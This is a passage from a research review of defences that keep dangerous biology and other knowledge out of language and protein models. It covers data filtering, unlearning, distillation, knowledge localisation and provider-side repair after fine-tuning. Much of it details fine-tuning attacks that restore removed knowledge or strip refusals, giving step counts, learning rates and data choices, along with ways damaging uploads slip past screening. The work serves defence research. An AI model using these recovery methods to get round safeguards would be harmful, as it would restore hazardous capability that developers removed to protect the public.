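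*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that an attacker needs "up to" 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. On that reading, the protection ends at roughly 10,000 steps. The published curves also average the four runs, while an attacker would keep the best run.

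Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology unchanged. The filtered models had no suppressed knowledge for unrelated text to bring back, unlike the unlearned models in the benign relearning experiments.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods, to see if this worked better than leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with wrong facts and mixed the rewrites into the final stage of pretraining. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on sensitive biology. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, and that rewriting each paper separately did not give them consistent false beliefs.

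### Why another attack succeeded in 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strongly filtered model, and their result seems to contradict the 10,000 steps of resistance that *Deep Ignorance* reported. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model reached only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps and finished at 61.8%. Unlearned models needed 20 to 66 steps at the higher rate, so the filtered model still resisted the longest.

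The two attacks differed in almost every respect.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio |
| Data per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Length of attack | about 10,000 steps | 510 steps at the lower rate, 126 at the higher |
| Test | WMDP-Bio without shortcuts, and cloze test | 255 other questions from the ordinary exam |

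The learning rate probably explains little. The rate in *Deep Ignorance* lies between the other two, and its attack was far longer. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure the longer attack could move them about 50 times as far. A higher rate might still have worked better, as it often did against unlearned models.

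The training data explain more. In 126 steps, the model trained on about 750 exam questions, once each. Exam questions consist almost entirely of facts that an examiner might ask about, while a paper contains only a few such facts among thousands of words of other material. The questions also show how the examiners write right and wrong answers. Practice on other exams had added only about two points in *Deep Ignorance*, so most of the 21-point gain must have come from something particular to this exam.

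Shortcuts could account for much of the gain. The filtered model initially answered 49% of the 405 guessable questions correctly. If the attack had taught it to answer all of them, its score on the full exam would have risen by about 16 points. To reach 61.8%, it would then have needed about 44% on the remaining questions, compared with 34.7% before the attack. Even at this upper limit, the known shortcuts leave at least a few points unexplained, assuming guessable questions were as common among the 255 test questions as in the whole exam.

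The unfiltered model was trained on everything that the filter removed, yet it scored only 52.8% on the full exam. A filtered model reached 61.8% after the attack, so it must have learned more from the attack than the missing knowledge, or learned to use what it knew in a way that suits this exam.

Most of the conflict therefore disappears, because the two tests measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* measured how fast a filtered model learns from scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues measured how fast it learns to pass an exam when trained on that exam's own questions. Scoring the model from the 126-step attack on the version of the exam without shortcuts would show how much biology it had learned. Until someone does that, the 10,000-step figure is a result for one kind of data at one learning rate and cannot serve as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

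A comparison with the unlearned models is also uncertain, because those were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model trained on much more data. Rosati and colleagues did not report the same attack on the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtered model may have needed some of the extra steps because it learns slowly, regardless of what its developers removed from the training data.

They did find that larger batches helped. With settings that allow up to 160 questions per update, the filtered model passed 60% in around 200 steps, even at the lower learning rate. They suggest that filtering may make the gradients from small batches misleading. But if every step used all 160 questions, the attack went through the training questions about 31 times, compared with three in the 510-step run, and the extra repetition alone might explain the improvement.

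### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned in pretraining if a user pastes a relevant paper into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool.

*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of papers on sensitive biology. In closed-book mode, the model being tested saw only the question. In open-book mode, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. Circuit breaking worked in open-book mode, where filtering failed, because it disrupts the processing of text on the subject wherever that text comes from. Models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone.

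No tested model, including those that combined data filtering with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied an abstract containing the answer. Fine-tuning presumably removed the protection circuit breaking had added, so the model only had to find the answer in the abstract.

The researchers reply that someone who can find the right text could read it without a model's help. That holds for their test, whose questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is less convincing for a difficult paper that a novice can find but not understand, since language models are good at explaining texts. A filtered model may be worse at explaining material on a subject it was never trained on, but the open-book test was too easy to measure that.

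The same weakness could be useful when a model stays on the provider's servers. The provider could offer everyone the same filtered model and give trusted researchers a library of sensitive papers for it to consult. An open-weight developer cannot limit this capability to trusted researchers, because anyone can assemble a library.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise ordinary page. Language models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early model trained on English web pages, learned some French from the occasional French phrases in them.

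Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, its close neighbour. A classifier with 224 million parameters labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. The training loss then becomes

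L = − sum over t of m_t · log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With this method, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. A stricter method, removal, also replaces them with a placeholder, so that the model never sees them.

The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. They express the strength of a filter as a slowdown,

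S = C / C₀(L_med)

where C is the computing power that went into the filtered model, L_med is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L_med) is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, S was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The largest model, in other words, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

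The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. If the study balanced model size and data, computing power grew roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model took about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing power would then be smaller than any in the study. The direction of the trend does not depend on the extrapolation, because the slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored close to guessing on two medical exams, and token filtering caused only a slight loss in biology.

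### How token filtering compares with RMU

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same to an unfiltered model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed with RMU, and chose the learning rate that worked fastest on each model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens against document filtering as against RMU, about three times as many against loss masking, and 13 times as many against removal.

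The advantage of document filtering is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering beat the alternatives by more than a factor of ten. The results are hard to compare directly because the models in this study were smaller, the subject was broader, and the measure was text prediction instead of exam answers. But they suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on how precisely the developer can find the unwanted material.

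Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but an attacker needed fewer tokens, relative to the number used in pretraining, to close the gap. That ratio fell even faster for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some general ability. They also warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through or from examples in its prompt.

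### Protein models recover quickly

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model, which treats a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers have already left viral data out of the training data for two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

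The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the open ESM-2 family. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. As with text, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Without filtering, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. With a slightly looser filter, which removed the viral proteins but not their relatives, they improved by only 0.071. Predictions for other proteins improved equally with and without the filter.

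Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins undid the protection at every model size, restoring almost all the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Even for the largest model, the computing time cost under $80. After the same further training on laboratory measurements, the recovered model and the unfiltered one ended within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins, so recovery had restored more than the score on a single test.

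This is the strongest evidence against the idea that it must be hard to teach a model something it never learned. The filtered models were trained without any viral proteins, so their quick recovery cannot have come from suppressed knowledge. They had learned how proteins work in general, and most of that evidently carries over to viruses. A language model that has learned chemistry and cell biology well may likewise learn about weapons more easily.

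Access to data made the attack easier, too. Viral proteins are in public databases, and the cost estimate leaves out the work of finding and sorting them. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a shortage of good texts may hold back an attacker more than a shortage of computing power, because genuinely dangerous material takes expertise to collect. It acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting this material relates to the success of training on it. Where the material is public, filtering gives little protection against someone who can fine-tune a model.

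The largest protein model took between 14 and 24 billion billion calculations to recover, compared with at most 4.6 billion billion for the 650-million-parameter model. It also needed more tokens, and since every protein model was pretrained on the same number of tokens, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues point out that Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Part of the difference may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the number of tokens needed for recovery could have risen with size in their study too, even as the share fell. The protein results also come from one training run per model, in a model family that is relatively weak at viral proteins.

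### Why attitudes are harder to filter

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues, removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, then safety-trained their models. Some of these models were easier to manipulate than models trained on the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

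*Deep Ignorance* offers a narrower explanation. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small part of the training data, so removing that part removes the fact. Removing specific documents doesn't remove an attitude in the same way, because an attitude doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model can agree to a harmful request in the same ordinary words it uses to agree to any other, and it learns those words from all of its training data.

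The researchers tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data filtered to remove harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. After up to 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average. It was also considerably easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt. These are small models, but the results fit the distinction between knowledge and attitudes.

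A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject, because a model that knows nothing about it can make up an answer. Rathi and Radford found that how well a model learns to do this depends on the kind of filtering. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and did not refuse notably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

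They attribute the success of token removal to the simplicity of the task, since the model only has to distinguish words it has practised from words it has not. Recognising toxic text is harder because the same words also occur in harmless sentences. As this explanation implies, they found that the filtered models were worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, though almost as good at identifying medical text. A developer who filters out a whole subject will therefore find it hard to make the model refuse one part of it and discuss another.

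### Filtering in released models

By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. In a more concrete case, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

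According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes filtered out of its pretraining data, which improved some abilities that could serve both research and misuse. The experiment cannot show how much of the lost performance came back, because there is no unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

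## Removing knowledge by distillation, localization and suppression

A developer who relies on data filtering has to find nearly all the dangerous text before pretraining begins, and has to start again if the finished model still contains too much dangerous knowledge. Ordinary unlearning needs only a small sample of that text and works on a finished model, but a short attack usually reverses it. Several newer methods aim to match the durability of filtering with less demanding requirements. One trains another model on the outputs of an unlearned model. Others work during pretraining, either by controlling where the model stores dangerous knowledge or by repeatedly suppressing it.

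### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an experiment on why changing a model's answers is not enough to remove knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove. A second model, trained only on the English, represented perfect removal. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until their predictions were almost identical. They trained a randomly initialized network to do the same.

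All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two.

Distillation trains one model (the student) to copy the predictions of another (the teacher). It changes the student's weights only as much as is needed to match those predictions. The bilingual model could match them by no longer using its Korean, so training didn't require erasing the Korean from its weights. The random network started with no Korean and learned very little of it from the teacher's predictions.

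In practice a developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. One of their unlearning methods, maximum entropy, rewards evenly spread predictions on unwanted text, as TAR's loss does. This method raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 and left the loss on English almost unchanged. A randomly initialized network distilled from this teacher relearned Korean far more slowly than the teacher did. With some teachers, the student relearned Korean nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

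How well the student resisted relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In a second test, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Maximum entropy left 80% accuracy on the operations to be kept and 1.3% on those to be removed, compared with 62% and 6.8% for RMU. The student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the maximum entropy model.

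### UNDO and the noise level

Distilling into a random network took Lee and colleagues as many training steps as pretraining had. Their cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights like those of a new network, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the old model they replace. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small random number. The student then trains to copy the unlearned model, without the added noise, until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted material or completes one pass through the pretraining data.

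The noise damages both wanted and unwanted knowledge, but the teacher's outputs contain only the wanted part. A higher α therefore destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair then takes more computing power. In the language test, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computing power used for repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing power as the retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

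The relearning attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. Ordinary unlearning lost much of its effect within 40 steps. SAM and RepNoise had also weakened considerably by step 500, while UNDO stayed close to retraining on filtered data.

The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model they tried and the only one that another developer had pretrained. They could afford to distil on just 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used for pretraining. With so little repair, the model tolerated little damage:

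| α | General exam (MMLU) after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well on the small models, Gemma scored no better than guessing. At 0.25, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short repair. In the language test, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. A large developer could pay for that much training on an important model, but until one tries this on a larger model, the strong results apply only to models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

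A teacher's outputs may also transmit more than they appear to contain. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from seemingly unrelated data. The original theory, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises it, predicts this when the student starts close enough to the teacher, as UNDO's student does when α is low. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data and architectures, so a completely new network may also be vulnerable. The traits in that work were preferences, and a body of technical knowledge may be much harder to transmit by accident. The slow relearning of Korean suggests that the student acquired little of it from the teacher.

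### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, localize unwanted knowledge in deletable weights during pretraining, using selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treat each piece of text according to its label:

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
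- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

SGTM may improve on filtering for the last group of text, because some unwanted text always escapes the labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they take most of the updates from unlabelled text on the same subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter using the same labels would have kept all of it in the training data. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model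 performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on just under a million Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This proportion fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

### SGTM under attack

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels to identify biology articles. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

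The attack fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM tied with the strict filter, but the SGTM model was also slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model may take longer to learn anything, including biology. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weak filter, and stayed ahead of the strict filter only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weak filter's at the start, which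 suggests that SGTM had hidden some of the knowledge instead of keeping it out. Even so, SGTM remained far ahead of RMU.

SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general ability, which is expensive for a large developer. Filtering has no equivalent overhead because the training time it frees goes to other text. SGTM preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one.

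The main weakness of the evidence is that the models, at 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful results on exams such as WMDP, so all the comparisons rely on how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Larger models and finished models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended localization to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. A provider can switch modules on or off to offer versions with different knowledge from a single training run. Training with GRAM took no more compute than training an ordinary model, and its results stayed close to those of data filtering at every model size.

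GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured what remained of the removed subjects by finding how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss. This point was 60% of the way through for GRAM and 85% for filtering, so neither removed the subjects completely. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a larger one to bring back part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

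Both methods require a new pretraining run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead move knowledge around in a finished model (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*). Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, trains the router to send hazardous text to them, and deletes them before release. A light round of RMU then suppresses the hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model. They tested REX on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is several times larger than any GRAM model. Its WMDP-Bio score was 80.8% with the extra experts and 32.4% without them, while its MMLU score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%.

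Jin and colleagues report that REX was the only method they tested that kept its effect after 250 million tokens of further fine-tuning. The REX model's score rose to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with ordinary RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they fine-tuned the REX model with its extra experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge could collect in those experts. This procedure suits a developer who wants to finish training a model before release. The result is little evidence of how REX would hold up against an attacker, who would receive the model without those experts and train the remaining weights.

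Such an attack would probably work at least in part. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step brought it down to 29.6%. Further training often reverses RMU, and fine-tuning Intern-S2 raised its score back to 55.0% even with the experts attached.

### Pushing against a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering removes an unwanted subject from a model's training data but doesn't train the model against that subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add that training in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted subject and removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages. They then pretrained a model on the rest, and after every 50 ordinary steps took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

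Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to wreck it. Here, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps repair the general damage, but they repair less of the medical damage because the training data contain little medicine. Glarou and Jaggi compared plain gradient ascent with six more elaborate objectives on their smallest model, and it gave the best balance of resistance and general ability.

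Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER has to keep separate averages for ordinary and suppressing steps. When the two kinds of steps shared averages in the smallest model, the loss on biology, knowledge the researchers wanted to preserve, rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Most of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

The attacker fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive, using the learning rate that worked fastest. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed before it could predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

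| Model size | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to 20-fold. The method increased pretraining compute by about 2% and memory by a third to a half. At the largest size, the model's general loss was only 0.01 higher than without any filtering, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model trained on filtered documents.

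The weakest point is that a little training undid the protection. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the protection lasted about 51 steps in the largest DETER model and two or three in the filtered one. One more step for the filtered model would have cut the factor of 20 to about 15. DETER's advantage over token filtering also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens, after which the DETER model did at least as well on medical exam questions as the token-filtered one.

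### Why 0.10 million tokens and 300 million can both be right

*Deep Ignorance* reported that models protected by document filtering resisted attacks of about 300 million tokens. A document-filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens in the DETER experiments, and another did so after 92 million in the SGTM experiments.

| Study | Model size | Measure of recovery | Tokens for the filtered model | Share of pretraining tokens |
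|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | accuracy on a biothreat exam | up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | prediction of Wikipedia biology | 92 million | about 2% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | prediction of PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The choice of measure probably explains most of the gap. Before the attack, the largest filtered model in the DETER study had a loss on PubMed papers only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so a few training steps on real papers gave the attacked model an advantage in style and vocabulary that could make up for missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the 521-million-parameter models on answers to medical exam questions, at the point where the filtered model had caught up on PubMed. After 0.12 million tokens of training,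 its loss on the exam answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before the attack, so by this measure the attack had restored no medical knowledge.

The SGTM attack had a much harder target. The unfiltered model in that experiment had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used other articles from the same source. The attacker had to make up for most of that training and gained nothing from a change of style.

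The subject also matters, because medicine is broad and a model learns much of it from ordinary text that no filter would remove, whereas the biothreat exam tests specialised facts. Model size may contribute too, since a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens learns more, which leaves an attacker more to restore. But filtered models in the DETER study needed no more tokens at 1.03 billion parameters than at 113 million, so size is unlikely to account for much of the three-thousandfold gap.

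Ratios between methods don't carry over from one study to another either. Document filtering outlasted RMU by a factor of six or seven in the SGTM experiments but only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The DETER experiments applied RMU on top of filtering, so they don't measure how long unlearning lasts alone. Multiplying the 300 million tokens of *Deep Ignorance* by DETER's factor of 20 also wouldn't show that a suppressed model can withstand 6 billion. Testing that would require training a suppressed model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, attacking it with the same biology papers and giving it the same exam.

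## The view that the provider should guard the update

The defences described so far have to keep working after the developer has lost control of the weights, but a company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps that control. Some researchers conclude that a hosted model's safeguards need not survive every possible update, because the provider chooses which updates to run and which tuned models to serve.

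In the terms used earlier, an open-weight release needs H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack an adversary can afford, whereas a provider needs it only for the models it serves. If a customer uploads the dataset D, the provider can screen it (S), choose the training method (T) and repair the result (R). It then serves

m = R(T(θ, S(D)))

only if H(m) ≤ τ. If m fails the test, the provider can discard it and still has the original θ. The cost falls partly on honest customers, whose jobs may fail or whose models may do their task less well.

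Hosting also gives the provider a reason to guard the update. *Surgery* (2026) argues that hosting makes the provider fully responsible for safety and possibly legally liable for harmful output. But the provider has less control than many studies assume. According to *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), commercial services let customers choose the data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

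### Screening the upload

Before training, the provider can run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject the job or remove whatever the classifier flags. A softer method keeps every example but gives each one a weight:

L = Σ w_i · ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is the ordinary training loss on example i, and w_i is close to zero if the example is probably harmful. The Bayesian data scheduler, a defence covered in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), sets these weights from an estimate of how likely each example is to be safe. The provider can then reduce the influence of a doubtful example without making a yes-or-no decision about it.

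Researchers have shown that checking examples one by one can miss uploads that weaken a model's safeguards. Some damaging data also contains no harmful content for screening to catch, such as the Alpaca data that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023. Most provider-side research therefore assumes that some damaging data will get through.

### Mixing in safety examples

During training, the provider can add refusal examples of its own. Lisa, which Huang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, alternates between a phase of training on refusals and a phase on the customer's data. In each phase it minimises

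L(θ) + (ρ/2) · ‖θ − θ_last‖²

where L is the loss on that phase's data, θ_last is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets how strongly the second term holds the weights near that point. Without the second term, a long phase on the customer's data could move the weights too far for a short phase of refusals to bring them back.

### Limiting what training can change

Constrained fine-tuning limits changes to the model's predictions instead of its weights. It is the penalty that Qi, Panda and colleagues used to protect the first tokens of an answer. For each token t of a training answer, let r_t be the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original safe model. The loss is

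L = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log r_t)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its gradient is the ordinary training gradient with each token multiplied by

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t).

Every token starts with a weight of 1. When a token becomes three times as likely as it was at the start, its weight falls to 0.2 if β_t = 2 but only to about 0.95 if β_t = 0.1. The provider sets β_t high for the first few tokens and low for the rest, so training soon stops changing how answers begin but can keep changing what follows.

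Safe LoRA, from Hsu and colleagues (2024), trims the customer's update after training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of an unsafe model from those of a safety-trained one and treats the directions in that difference as safe. It then projects the update onto those directions. If the cosine between the update and its projection is below a threshold, it keeps only the projection. Suppose an update moves 3 units along the safe directions and 4 units at right angles to them. The cosine is then 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA would discard the 4 units, along with anything useful the model had learned in that direction.

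Li and colleagues found that this can make a model worse at its intended task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of harmful examples and dialogues to summarise. Safe LoRA raised the share of safe responses from 11% to 83%, but the summarisation score fell from 47% to 8%. When all the uploaded examples were harmful, only 8% to 23% of the model's responses were safe with Safe LoRA. Li and colleagues used full-parameter fine-tuning, which is a harder setting for the method than the LoRA updates it is named after.

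### Repairing the tuned model

A provider can also leave the customer's training unchanged and restore refusals afterwards. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) points out that the provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how the model changed or whether the customer will tune it again. A practical repair must therefore work without that information.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that one refusal example is enough. To find it, they start with 256 harmful requests paired with refusals and choose the selection w that minimises

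KL(θ₀, θ(w)) on harmful requests + KL(θ*, θ(w)) on the customer's task + λ‖w‖².

KL measures how much two models' predictions differ. Here θ₀ is the original safe model, θ* is the tuned model, and θ(w) is the tuned model after further training on the selected refusals. The repaired model should thus respond to harmful requests like the original and do the customer's task like the tuned one. The selected example is a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal, and the repair trains on it ten times at a learning rate of 0.00002.

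The table shows their comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on the harmless task of writing database queries. Antidote is a repair method that removes weights associated with harmful output, and STAR-DSS adjusts the training token by token according to a safety signal.

| Method | Attack success rate | Score on customer's task | Extra processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.4% | 99.4 | none |
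| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Single-example repair | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The single-example repair did best, but its developers ran the comparison, and the ranking may not hold in other tests. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found that over 60% of 24 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defence.

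### How far one example goes

Zhang and colleagues also repaired models that had trained on openly harmful data. After 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 95.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 98.5% for Mistral-7B and 98.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The repair lowered these rates to 0.0%, 16.4% and 10.0%. This left Mistral and Qwen slightly safer than before the attack, when their rates were 23.6% and 12.1%, but Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six. Results were almost the same after 1,000 harmful examples. The repair also worked when the harmful data taught the model to obey unconditionally, to misbehave only when it saw a hidden trigger, or to give a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair.

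For GPT-4.1, the researchers had to use ten refusal examples because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer. The attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0%. Across the three open-weight models, scores on the customers' tasks fell by at most 0.3 points.

The choice of example affects how well the defense works. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues explain the success of general refusals by the shape of the gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest directions account for 92% of the squared size of a refusal example's gradient, and they largely overlap with the directions for the whole set of refusals, so training on one example changes the weights in much the same way as training on hundreds.

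They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps needed depends on the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, not on the number of weights. The proof covers only how fast the training loss falls. The evidence that a model trained on one refusal will refuse other requests comes from the experiments.

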